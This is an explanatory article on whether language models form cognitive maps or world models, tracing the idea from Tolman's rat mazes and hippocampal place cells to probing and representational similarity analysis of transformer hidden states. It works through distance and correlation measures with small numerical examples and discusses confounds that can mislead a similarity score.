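# Do language models form cognitive maps from text? World models, representational similarity analysis and the evidence on planning

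## What would count as a cognitive map or a world model in a language model?

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another that lets its owner infer routes or relations it has never directly experienced. The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948 to explain the behaviour of rats in mazes. Neuroscientists later tied it to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the mammalian brain, and researchers now ask whether large language models form cognitive maps too. These models learn mainly by predicting text, but the numbers they compute while reading about cities, board games or families often mirror the layout of what the text describes. A world model is a related idea: an internal representation of the states and rules of whatever produced the data. For a record of chess games, it would represent the positions of the pieces and the rules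 for moving them. Researchers disagree about what such a representation must do inside the model to count as either a cognitive map or a world model.

### Tolman's rats

Many American psychologists of Tolman's time explained maze learning as a chain of habits. In this account, a junction is a stimulus, a left turn is a response, and food at the end strengthens the connection between them. Tolman pointed to results that were hard to explain this way. In a latent learning experiment he ran with Charles Honzik, rats explored a maze for ten days without finding any food. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors soon fell to the level of rats that had found food on every run. The rats had apparently learned the layout before any reward could strengthen a habit.

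Tolman and Honzik also built a maze with a short, a middle and a long route to the food. The short and middle routes shared their final stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, most rats backed out and took the long route, although the middle one was their habitual second choice. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* (Spiers and Gilbert, 2015) describes how such rapid adjustments helped persuade Tolman that rats have a flexible representation of the maze. A map is at least sufficient to produce this behaviour. In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, simulated animals that learned the maze's layout and used it to plan reproduced the rats' choices.

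The most famous evidence for cognitive maps comes from shortcuts, and it has held up the worst. In the "sunburst" experiment of 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to cross a platform and follow a long, bending path to food. They then blocked the path and opened 18 new ones that fanned out from the platform, one of which pointed to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took that path, against about 8% expected by chance. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 47 such experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found that the animals preferred the shortcut in only 17% of them. In 32%, the animals favoured a path next to the one they had trained on, which looks more like habit than inference.

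A lamp also stood behind the food. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the rats could simply have headed for the lamp, without any stored layout. Duvelle and Grieves are less sure, because rats in later experiments showed no preference for paths that led towards a light, but Tolman never separated the lamp from the food and so could not rule the explanation out. Duvelle and Grieves think the maze's poor record does not refute the wider theory of cognitive maps, which also rests on other behavioural and neural evidence. Delmore's larger claim is that Tolman used "map" as a metaphor for the causes that intervene between stimulus and response, and never proposed a literal map in the head.

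Behaviour can wrongly suggest a map or fail to reveal one. *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* sets out four conditions that a shortcut must meet to count as evidence of a map. The animal must take it on the first attempt. No earlier reward may have taught the same movement, and no cue associated with the goal may be available. Path integration, in which an animal keeps a running sum of its own movements, must not be enough to explain the choice. Failure to take a shortcut is also hard to interpret. In one human version of the sunburst maze that Duvelle and Grieves discuss, groups that did not choose the shortcut pointed to the hidden goal as accurately as the group that chose it most often, so their choice of path did not reveal that they knew where the goal was.

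### From places to relations

The idea gained support from brain recordings in the early 1970s, when John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in one particular spot. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel built a theory on them in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, their map is an innate framework that organises experience, has Euclidean distances (the ordinary distances of school geometry), and stays fixed to the world while the animal moves. O'Keefe and Nadel meant a map that exists in the brain, and Delmore notes that they carefully distinguished it from Tolman's, which they regarded as a good metaphor.

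Such a map is most useful when a familiar route fails. Spiers and Gilbert contrast a model-based system, which uses an internal representation of the environment to search possible paths and pick the shortest, with a model-free system, which stores the actions that have worked in each situation. The model-free system needs less computation, but it may have no useful action stored for when a path is blocked.

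A cognitive map need not represent physical space. Streets, friendships and family ties all form graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, a computational model of the hippocampus from 2020, builds on the proposal that spatial and non-spatial problems can both take this form. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* describes an experiment in which participants learned how competent and how popular a set of entrepreneurs were, so that each entrepreneur had a position on a plane with those two traits as its axes. When the participants later had to choose the best partners, their brains appeared to draw on a map of that plane. *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space* reviews other studies that found hippocampal activity reflecting the number of links between two items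 on a graph.

Kinship is a convenient case for language models because a sentence or two can state the whole structure. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) gives the example that if Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. The grandmother relation is not stated, so answering correctly requires combining the two links that are.

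### How a language model processes text, and how researchers look inside

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, or list of numbers. It then updates these vectors through a series of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state and usually contains thousands of numbers. The model uses the final token's hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model to predict better.

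Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. The model computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of the accompanying value it adds to the current token's hidden state. In "Alice has daughter Beth", attention can bring information about Alice and about the word "daughter" into the hidden state at "Beth". When the model processes a question later in the prompt, it can use the sentence only through the keys and values it computed while reading it. Qin and colleagues therefore look for a cognitive map in how hidden states, keys and values organise information.

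Older language technology used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that tend to occur near it. "Bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans, whereas a transformer produces different hidden states for the two. Static embeddings are a useful baseline because, if they already contain a layout of cities, a transformer may need only word statistics to produce one.

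The simplest tool for reading hidden states is a linear probe, a linear predictor that a researcher trains to recover some property from them. For latitude, the researcher collects the hidden states for many city names and fits the formula

latitude ≈ w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h) and b is a constant. If the formula also gives roughly the right latitude for cities that played no part in the fitting, the hidden states carry information about latitude.

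Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without needing a target property. Using the top two directions as axes, researchers can plot vectors with thousands of dimensions in two. A researcher might plot the hidden states for the twelve months this way to see whether they fall on a line, form a ring or scatter without order. The plot omits variation in the other directions, which may include information the model uses.

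Researchers use probes and PCA only to observe a model's hidden states. In an intervention, they change those states to see whether the output changes as predicted. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses an example by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They studied how models answer questions about capital cities and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the hidden state, which shifts the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model processed other countries, the output changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". But the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it moved the right capital up the model's ranking without making it the answer.

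### Four tests of rising strength

Evidence that a language model contains a map comes in four strengths. The weakest is decoding, in which a probe or similar tool reads a property from the model's hidden states. Decoding shows that the information is there, but because the probe is itself trained, it may pick up a weak signal that the rest of the model doesn't use.

Another test is to match distances. Researchers take a reference structure, a known layout such as a street grid or a family tree, and check whether items close together in it also have similar hidden states. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this by correlating distances in the reference structure with distances between hidden states. This is more demanding than probing because a good match depends on the arrangement of all the items at once, while a probe can succeed on a single direction among thousands. Even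 with a good match, the representation may be inert, meaning that researchers can read the structure from the hidden states but it plays no causal part in the model's answer.

To show that the model uses the structure, researchers have to intervene on it and change the model's answer in the way they predicted. Suppose a researcher shifts the hidden state for "Lyon" towards the region that corresponds to Poland. If the model uses the structure to answer questions about countries, it should become more likely to place Lyon in Poland. The answer has to shift towards Poland in particular, because random damage to a hidden state can also alter an answer.

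The hardest test is reuse, where the model must apply the structure to a task other than the one it formed the structure for. For example, a model might read a street-by-street description of a walk through a town and then have to name a detour around a closed road. Tolman's detour and shortcut experiments were tests of this kind. Reuse also comes closest to the definition of a cognitive map, which has to yield routes that its owner never travelled.

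A structure can pass a harder test and fail an easier one. For example, a model could use a latitude direction in its answers even though the overall distances between its city vectors look nothing like geographic distances, because differences in language or population dominate them. A correct answer on a new task does not prove that the model used the map, but the case is much stronger if intervening on the map also changes the model's answers on that task.

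### What people mean by "world model"

Published definitions of "world model" differ in how much of this evidence they require. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) collects several. The loosest requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. On a generous reading, decodable structure that matches a reference layout would qualify, even if the model does not act on it. Another requires representations to preserve the environment's causal structure as far as an agent's tasks need it, but does not specify how to show that the agent uses that structure. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul's definition requires representations that preserve the structure of real entities, relations and processes and are also "behaviorally efficacious", so a structural match that does not affect behavior would fail.

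In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, the definition of a world model is more formal. The model takes the current state and an action and computes a representation that can be used to predict the next state. An agent can run such a model forward to compare actions before acting, which comes close to reuse. But the definition doesn't require any particular internal geometry, so a network could predict every next state correctly even if the distances between its hidden states matched no map.

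Mitchell also presents a scale by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. In the solar system example, the lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which can show which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show their future positions. Predicting how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. Mitchell compared word-embedding spaces to maps, and a language model's ability to track who does what in a story to an orrery. At the time of writing, Mitchell knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators in language models. This ranking is largely independent of the four tests, because a language model could rely heavily on an internal map of cities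 and still be unable to answer questions about anything that moves.

### Structural correspondence

These definitions raise an older philosophical question about what makes one thing a representation of another. Williams works from a popular answer, structural correspondence. Two structures correspond if their parts can be paired so that relations among the parts of one preserve the relations among the parts of the other. The relations can differ in kind. For example, place cells for adjacent locations tend to have strong excitatory connections, so connection strength in the brain corresponds to nearness in the world.

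Correspondences can arise by chance. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity, which requires later processing to respond to the internal relations. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might mirror something outside the brain, but they would fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. The second is success relevance, which requires the system to do better at its task because its internal structure resembles that particular outside structure. Interventions such as the one on capital cities provide evidence about causal sensitivity. They do not by themselves establish success relevance,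 since a model might depend on an internal layout that helps for some other reason.

When a text-only model's internal structure matches the world, the obvious other explanation is the statistics of words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the general worry in 2020 with an imagined octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never encountered a coconut and so, they argue, cannot know what "coconut" means. Williams applies a version of this worry to maps. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model that has captured only how people use colour words will also match the similarities between real colours, as a side effect.

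Which match counts depends on the model's task, which Williams determines from its training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model trained only to predict the next token would still succeed with "Warsaw", because people would keep writing it. After further training on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness, the model would be judged by a different standard, and "Warsaw" would be a mistake. But a model trained only on prediction might still represent the true capitals as a step towards predicting what people write, so its training alone does not show which structure it uses.

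Williams proposes testing this by adjusting the geometry of a layer to fit either the real-world structure or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The test works only where the two differ, as they probably do for Australia, which may well be mentioned more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Yida Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with two models and the locations of cities. When they pushed hidden states away from the positions that matched a city's true coordinates, the models became markedly worse at naming its country. Pushing towards those positions helped only a little. Williams considers this result only suggestive. Chen's team scored the answers against real geography, although the models were trained only to predict text, and did not test whether a layout based on word statistics would have mattered just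 as much.

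## How does representational similarity analysis test for a map?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates distances between a model's hidden states with distances in a reference structure. It comes from psychology and neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare minds, brains and computer models even though these have no parts in common.

### Origins

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman considered how a mental representation could correspond to an object without resembling it. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more similar to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this structural correspondence a second-order isomorphism.

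Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the idea into a procedure for neuroscience. They wanted to use brain activity to test computational models, but a brain scanner measures small volumes of tissue called voxels, and nobody knows which voxel should correspond to which unit of a model. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, or a person's with a monkey's. The procedure avoids this problem by measuring how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ within each system, then comparing the two tables of differences. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that working out which units correspond can be difficult and generally takes a separate set of experimental data.

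Hidden states from different language models can't be compared number by number. A hidden state has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, and the hundredth number in one has no connection to the hundredth in the other. A location on a map has only two coordinates. But in all three cases, the distances between twenty towns fill a 20-by-20 table, and these tables can be compared directly. Distances also stay the same when all the vectors rotate or shift together, so it doesn't matter which directions in the model's vector space correspond to north and east.

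### From hidden states to a correlation

The researcher first chooses the items and runs the model on text that mentions them. Each pair of items has one distance, so n items give n(n − 1)/2 distances, or 190 for twenty towns. An item's hidden state also reflects the surrounding text, so researchers often average it over several contexts. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, took hidden states for 5,000 English nouns and, in one condition, averaged each noun over 50 sentences. When a noun had several tokens, they averaged over those too.

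The next choice is how to measure distance. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is

d(i, j) = √Σₖ(hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ)²,

where hᵢₖ is the k-th number in the hidden state for item i. Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors and depends only on the angle between them:

d(i, j) = 1 − (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖).

A transformer's hidden states tend to point in similar directions, which can give any two words a high cosine similarity. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore subtracted the average vector of the whole vocabulary from each word's vector before computing cosines.

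Noise also distorts distances. Random variation pushes each averaged vector away from its true position, and in a space with many dimensions it nearly always makes two vectors look further apart than they are. van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that uneven noise can even change which pairs look closest. In a language model, this could happen if some words appeared in fewer contexts than others. A cross-validated distance removes the bias by multiplying differences from two independent sets of measurements:

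d(i, j) = (hᵢ − hⱼ) · (h′ᵢ − h′ⱼ),

where h and h′ are averages over separate sets of contexts. The random errors in the two sets cancel out on average.

The researcher enters the distances into a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each item, and builds a second matrix from the reference structure. Both matrices have zeros on the diagonal, because each item is at distance zero from itself, and their lower halves repeat their upper halves. The researcher therefore correlates only the entries above the diagonal in the two matrices.

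Pearson's correlation measures how closely two lists follow a straight-line relationship. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, usually prefer a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances from smallest to largest. A model can then score well even if towns twice as far apart on the ground do not have hidden states twice as far apart.

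The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent data points. Distances in a matrix are not independent, because moving one town changes its distance to every other town. Researchers therefore repeatedly shuffle the item labels in one matrix, moving each item's row and column together, and recompute the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of labellings that give a correlation at least as high as the correct one, so a low p-value means that a match this close would rarely arise by chance.

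Finally, the researcher repeats the analysis for each layer, since the arrangement of items changes as the model processes them. The pattern across layers differs between models. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used a related test on 32 language models. It checked which of two words had a hidden state closer to that of a third, then compared the result with people's choices. In OpenELM-1.1B, agreement with people rose fairly steadily until the last third of the layers, whereas in Gemma2-2B it had two separate peaks. A study that reported only one layer could miss the best match, but picking the best of forty layers makes a high score by chance more likely. A fair shuffling test must therefore also pick the best layer for each shuffled labelling.

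### Four places on a line

Suppose places A, B, C and D lie on a straight road, one step apart, and a model represents them with the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3). The Euclidean distance between the vectors for A and C is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24. The calculation is the same for longer vectors. The table gives all six pairs, and tied distances each get the average of their ranks.

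| Pair | Steps on the road | Distance in the model | Rank on the road | Rank in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | √1 = 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| B–C | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| C–D | 1 | √4 = 2.00 | 2 | 3 |
| A–C | 2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 4.5 | 4 |
| B–D | 2 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 4.5 | 5 |
| A–D | 3 | √13 ≈ 3.61 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks. The average rank is 3.5 in both columns. Subtracting it from every rank, multiplying the two results for each pair and adding up the products gives 15. The squared differences from the average add up to 15 for the road and 17.5 for the model, so the correlation is

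ρ = 15 / √(15 × 17.5) ≈ 0.93.

In this example, every pair that is further apart on the road is also further apart in the model. The score is the highest possible for a model in which all six distances differ, because such a model cannot reproduce the fact that some pairs on the road are equally far apart.

The score depends on the choice of distance and correlation measures. Pearson's correlation for the same distances is 0.90. Cosine distance is undefined for A because the vector (0, 0) has no direction, but subtracting the average vector from each one first gives a rank correlation of 0.83. Kendall's τₐ compares every pair of the six distances, 15 in all. The road and model distances are in the same order in 11 pairs, and the road distances are tied in the other four, so τₐ is 11/15, or 0.73.

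Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τₐ when comparing references, some of which contain many ties. In their simulations, where the correct reference was known, two simplified references that grouped items into categories scored higher than the correct one on Spearman's correlation. The correct one scored highest on τₐ. Van den Bosch and colleagues now recommend a faster alternative, ρₐ, which is the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random. For the four places, ρₐ is 0.86.

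Four places are too few for a correlation of 0.93 to be significant at the customary 0.05 threshold, because they can be labelled in only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. One of these reverses the road, swapping A with D and B with C, which leaves every distance the same and so gives the same correlation. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/24, or about 0.083, even for a model that reproduced the road perfectly. Treating the six distances as independent would wrongly give a p-value of about 0.008.

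A fifth place on the road would lower the limit to 2/120. Nili and colleagues set the minimum for a shuffling test at seven items, but their software requires at least 20 because nobody had validated the procedure for very small sets. Twenty items can be labelled in more than 10¹⁸ ways, so researchers try a random sample.

More items would also help to rule out other explanations. From A to D, each letter is one step from the next both on the road and in the alphabet, so alphabetical order predicts the same matrix. A model with no information about the road could score 0.93 if its vectors followed the alphabet. Places spread over two dimensions, with names in no particular order, would separate the two explanations.

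### Choosing the reference distance

A reference matrix encodes a hypothesis about what the model represents. For example, two houses that face each other across a river, with the nearest bridge ten streets away, are close in a straight line but far apart on foot. A model with similar hidden states for the two houses would fit a map of coordinates better than a map of routes.

The two hypotheses can rank distances differently even in an open street grid. One café is three blocks east of the station, and another is two blocks east and two blocks north. The second is closer in a straight line (about 2.83 blocks against 3) but further along the streets (4 blocks against 3). Both measures rank most pairs of places similarly, though, so a high correlation with one usually comes with a high correlation with the other. A researcher therefore needs enough pairs that the measures rank differently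 to tell the hypotheses apart.

A third option is to measure how often a traveller who starts at one place can expect to visit another. If the traveller moves at random, the expected number of visits is

M(i, j) = Σₜ γᵗ P(at j after t steps, starting from i),

where t runs from zero upwards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. Neuroscientists call this the successor representation. It expresses the hypothesis that a system represents places by where they lead. If hardly anyone crosses the bridge, the two houses would be far apart by this measure even if the bridge were next door.

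Expected visits can differ between the two directions, so they don't always work as a distance. On the four-place road, a traveller at A must go to B, while a traveller at B goes to A only half the time. M(A, B) is twice M(B, A), although the two places are one step apart in both directions. A researcher can instead compare whole rows of M, so that two places count as close if they lead to the same places equally often.

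Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, show why it is worth testing rival references. They trained two neural networks to find a goal in a simulated maze. The networks had the same design apart from their output layers, but one learned to estimate the reward each action would bring, and the other learned directly which action to choose. The researchers then averaged the similarities between internal vectors for pairs of positions that the task's symmetry made equivalent, and for pairs that called for the same action. The first network represented the symmetrical positions alike, while the second grouped positions by action. Both solved the maze, so their behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference. Language models showed both patterns on a simple navigation task, depending on how the prompt described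 the task.

Halvagal and colleagues also checked how far the two hypotheses overlapped. Of the pairs that were equivalent by symmetry, 62% also called for the same action, so a network organised purely by symmetry would still show some grouping by action. But only 5% of the pairs that shared an action were equivalent by symmetry, so the overlap could not explain why the second network grouped positions by action.

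A significant correlation with a single reference is weak evidence for it. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, all but one of the candidate references were significantly related to the data, including several with very small correlations. They recommend testing many candidates against one another. They also estimate a noise ceiling, which is the score expected of the correct reference given the noise in the measurements. A reference that scores well below the ceiling leaves some of the structure unexplained.

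### Related measures

Researchers also study language models with several methods closely related to RSA. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) used two of them to measure how well a model's hidden states reflect a grid or line of words that the model has to work out from its prompt. They averaged the hidden states for each word over a 50-token window and compared the averages with the layout.

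The first measure, Dirichlet energy, looks at neighbours:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if items i and j are neighbours in the reference structure and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. It would also be low if all the hidden states were nearly identical, so Lepori and colleagues divide it by the same sum over all pairs. For the four places, the squared distances between neighbours are 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. The squared distances for all six pairs add up to 35, and the normalised energy is 7/35 = 0.20. It would be 0.50 if all the places were equally far apart, and 0.15 if the vectors lay evenly spaced on a straight line.

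Dirichlet energy treats all pairs that are not neighbours alike. It cannot tell whether a place four steps away is further off in the model than a place two steps away, except through their contribution to the total. The second measure takes account of this:

DC = Corr(‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖₂, ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖₁),

where gᵢ is the position of item i in the grid. The first distance is Euclidean, and the second is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the horizontal and vertical steps. Lepori and colleagues call this "distance correlation", a name that statisticians use for a different measure of dependence between variables. It is RSA with a particular choice of distances, and for the four places it equals the Pearson correlation of 0.90.

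Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead of distances. In its linear form, the researcher subtracts the average vector from each hidden state and the average position from each reference position. If kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the centred hidden states for items i and j, and lᵢⱼ is the inner product of their centred positions, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼlᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ²).

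The sums here include each item paired with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling the vectors does not change it. With the four places at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the road, CKA is 37.25/√(61.56 × 25), or about 0.95.

CKA is closely related to RSA. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe a version of RSA that corrects for the dependence between distances that share an item. When the noise is independent and equal across measurements, this version gives the same result as linear CKA. But the same four vectors scored 0.95 on CKA, 0.93 on Spearman's correlation and 0.73 on Kendall's τₐ, so a threshold for a "good" match on one measure can't be applied to another.

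### How RSA differs from a probe

A linear probe learns which numbers in a hidden state to use and can ignore the rest. RSA in its basic form has no learned weights, so every dimension contributes to the distances in proportion to how much it varies. Suppose the model's vectors for the four places had a third number, equal to 0 for A and C and 10 for B and D, which recorded something unrelated to the road. A probe could give this number a weight of zero and predict positions on the road as well as before. In RSA, however, the third number would dominate the distances. A and C, which are two steps apart, would become the closest pair, and the rank correlation would drop from 0.93 to 0.

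A low RSA score does not show that a model lacks a map. A high score can still be more informative than a successful probe. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that a classifier can separate two categories under many arrangements of the items, but the arrangement affects what later processing can do. If items form tight clusters, for example, later stages can easily treat each cluster as a group.

The probe's flexibility also lets it fit positions by accident. With three numbers for each place and a constant, a linear probe has four adjustable values, enough to fit any positions for four places. With a full-sized hidden state, a probe can easily fit a few hundred cities this way, so researchers test it on cities it wasn't trained on. Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023) preferred RSA partly for this reason in *Decoding In-Context Learning*. They argued that methods without trained parameters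 are less likely to pick up spurious patterns or memorise the data, although a probe can be more accurate.

The full dissimilarity matrix contains more information than the final score. According to *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, it captures what is available to any linear decoder. In the example with the third number, the road can still be recovered from the matrix, and only the single correlation hides it. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe a compromise between the two methods. A researcher computes a separate matrix for each feature or group of features and fits a weight to each. The weights cannot be negative, because no rescaling of a feature can bring together items that the feature separates. Like a probe, the fitted version needs to be tested on new data.

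### Uses on language models

Researchers were comparing artificial neural networks through their internal similarities before the name RSA existed. *Blackbox meets blackbox*, by Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), traces the idea to work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell in 2000. Abnar and colleagues applied it to several then-current language models and to brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They computed cosine similarities within each model or brain and correlated the results. The first and last layers of BERT, an early transformer, had a similarity of only about 0.35, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for the two layers in each of two older recurrent networks. All the models matched the brain data weakly, and the strength of the match did not track performance on language tasks. Abnar and colleagues warned that a correlation between two systems nobody understands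 explains little unless researchers also study how each one works.

Yousefi and colleagues built their reference matrix from a hypothesis instead of brain data. They gave Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B a few points on a line and asked for another point on the same line. The matrix had a 1 wherever two prompts described lines with the same slope and a 0 everywhere else. As the number of points in the prompt rose from two to eight, the models' errors fell and their hidden states matched the reference more closely in every layer tested except the first. Because the reference treated all different slopes as equally dissimilar, the result shows that the models separated the slopes but doesn't show whether they arranged them in order.

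Schiekiera and colleagues used RSA to test how much a model's answers reveal about its hidden states. They gave eight language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters two word-association tasks. In one, the model received a noun and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In the other, it produced any five words it associated with the noun. Across more than 17 million trials, they counted how often the model gave each word in response to each noun. They used these counts to calculate how similar the nouns were to one another, then compared those similarities with the similarities in the model's hidden states. They also compared the hidden states with references that did not use the model's own behaviour, including FastText, a set of static word embeddings.

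Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the hidden states, the Pearson correlation with the hidden states was 0.43 for choices from a list and 0.18 for free association. FastText scored 0.20, so the models' choices matched their hidden states much better than ordinary word statistics did. The average layout of the other seven models matched best, at 0.74, so much of what RSA detects in one language model is common to others. When Schiekiera and colleagues used all the references together to predict similarities between new words, including the choices from a list added only about 0.02 to the share of variance explained.

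The way Schiekiera and colleagues extracted the hidden states also changed the result. Averaging each noun's hidden state over 50 sentences gave a correlation of 0.35 with the model's choices from a list, while taking it from the task's own instructions gave 0.46. The best match came about 72% of the way through the layers with the first method, and around 30% with prompts that focused on the word itself. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about how strong a layout is, and in which layers it is strongest, because they used different text. The researchers note that they cannot tell from correlations whether the hidden states cause the model's choices, and they suggest interventions to find out.

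## What can a similarity score hide?

A model without a map can still score well on RSA, because crude groupings or another structure with a similar layout can produce a high score. A model that does have a map can score badly, often because a few large values in its hidden states outweigh the ones that hold the map. Researchers have remedies for most of these problems, but the remedies also have limits.

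### Groups that pass for a map

Suppose the model has only sorted the four places on the straight road into two groups, A with B and C with D. It could represent them with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 5) and (0, −1, 5). The distance within each group is 2, and all four distances between the groups are √27, or about 5.20. Swapping A with B leaves every distance the same, so the distances don't show which of the two is nearer to C on the road.

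The two short distances share rank 1.5 and the four long ones share rank 4.5. Spearman's rank correlation with the road is

ρ = 9 / √(15 × 12) ≈ 0.67.

The stricter measures give lower scores, 0.51 for ρₐ and 0.40 for Kendall's τₐ, but neither is close to zero. Adding places does not solve the problem. If twenty places lie along the road and the model only separates the first ten from the last ten, the rank correlation is about 0.71. This result would be highly significant in a label-shuffling test, because the match is not due to chance, but the test would not show whether the model represents anything beyond the two groups.

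Real items also fall into groups. Cities belong to countries and historical figures to centuries, so a model that represented only these groups could get a high similarity score when compared with a map or a timeline.

One remedy is to compute the correlation separately within each group. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* does this for 96 pictures of objects. Sixteen people arranged the pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and the researchers compared the distances between pictures with the distances between patterns of brain activity. Broad categories explained 59% of the variance in the judged distances and 39% in the brain data, so categories alone could have produced much of the overall match. But the two sets of distances also correlated within the groups of faces, bodies and artificial objects, and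 differences between those categories cannot explain that.

Another remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how well the model matches the road after a rival reference has explained what it can. The rival here is a matrix with 0 for two places in the same group and 1 for two places in different groups. If a is the correlation between model and road, b between model and grouping, and c between road and grouping, the partial correlation is

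(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

For the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3), which put the places in the right order and scored 0.93, b is 0.62 and c is 0.67. The partial correlation is 0.88, so the grouping explains little of the match. For the two-group model, b is 1 and a equals c, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, because the grouping explains all the variation in the model's distances.

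### Rival structures with the same layout

A partial correlation controls only for the alternative explanations a researcher has thought of. Suppose one system represents objects by their shape and another by how their surfaces reflect light. If the glossy objects in the test also tend to be round, like balloons and light bulbs, the two systems will have similar dissimilarity matrices even though they respond to different properties. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022).

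Researchers trained one network to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories, and another on copies in which the position of a single pixel indicated the category. They chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the first network. The second network relied entirely on the pixel and performed close to chance without it. Yet on images that contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the researchers used an unrelated arrangement of pixels.

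Few datasets would contain such a convenient pixel, so Dujmović and colleagues also tried positioning the pixels using only ordinary categories. They put the pixels for animate objects in one region and those for inanimate objects in another. Within the animate region, they clustered the pixels for faces separately from those for bodies. A network that relied on these pixels matched human brain scans as well as a normally trained network did. Many properties of real objects follow the same hierarchy. For example, cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as shape. The researchers conclude that such confounds are plausible in popular datasets, although their experiments do not show which published results depend on them.

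They consider RSA more useful when the reference expresses a definite hypothesis than when it comes from another system that nobody fully understands. A street grid is a definite hypothesis, but a rival hypothesis could still explain the same score. For example, nearby cities tend to share a language and appear in the same articles, so word statistics may predict much the same distances as geography.

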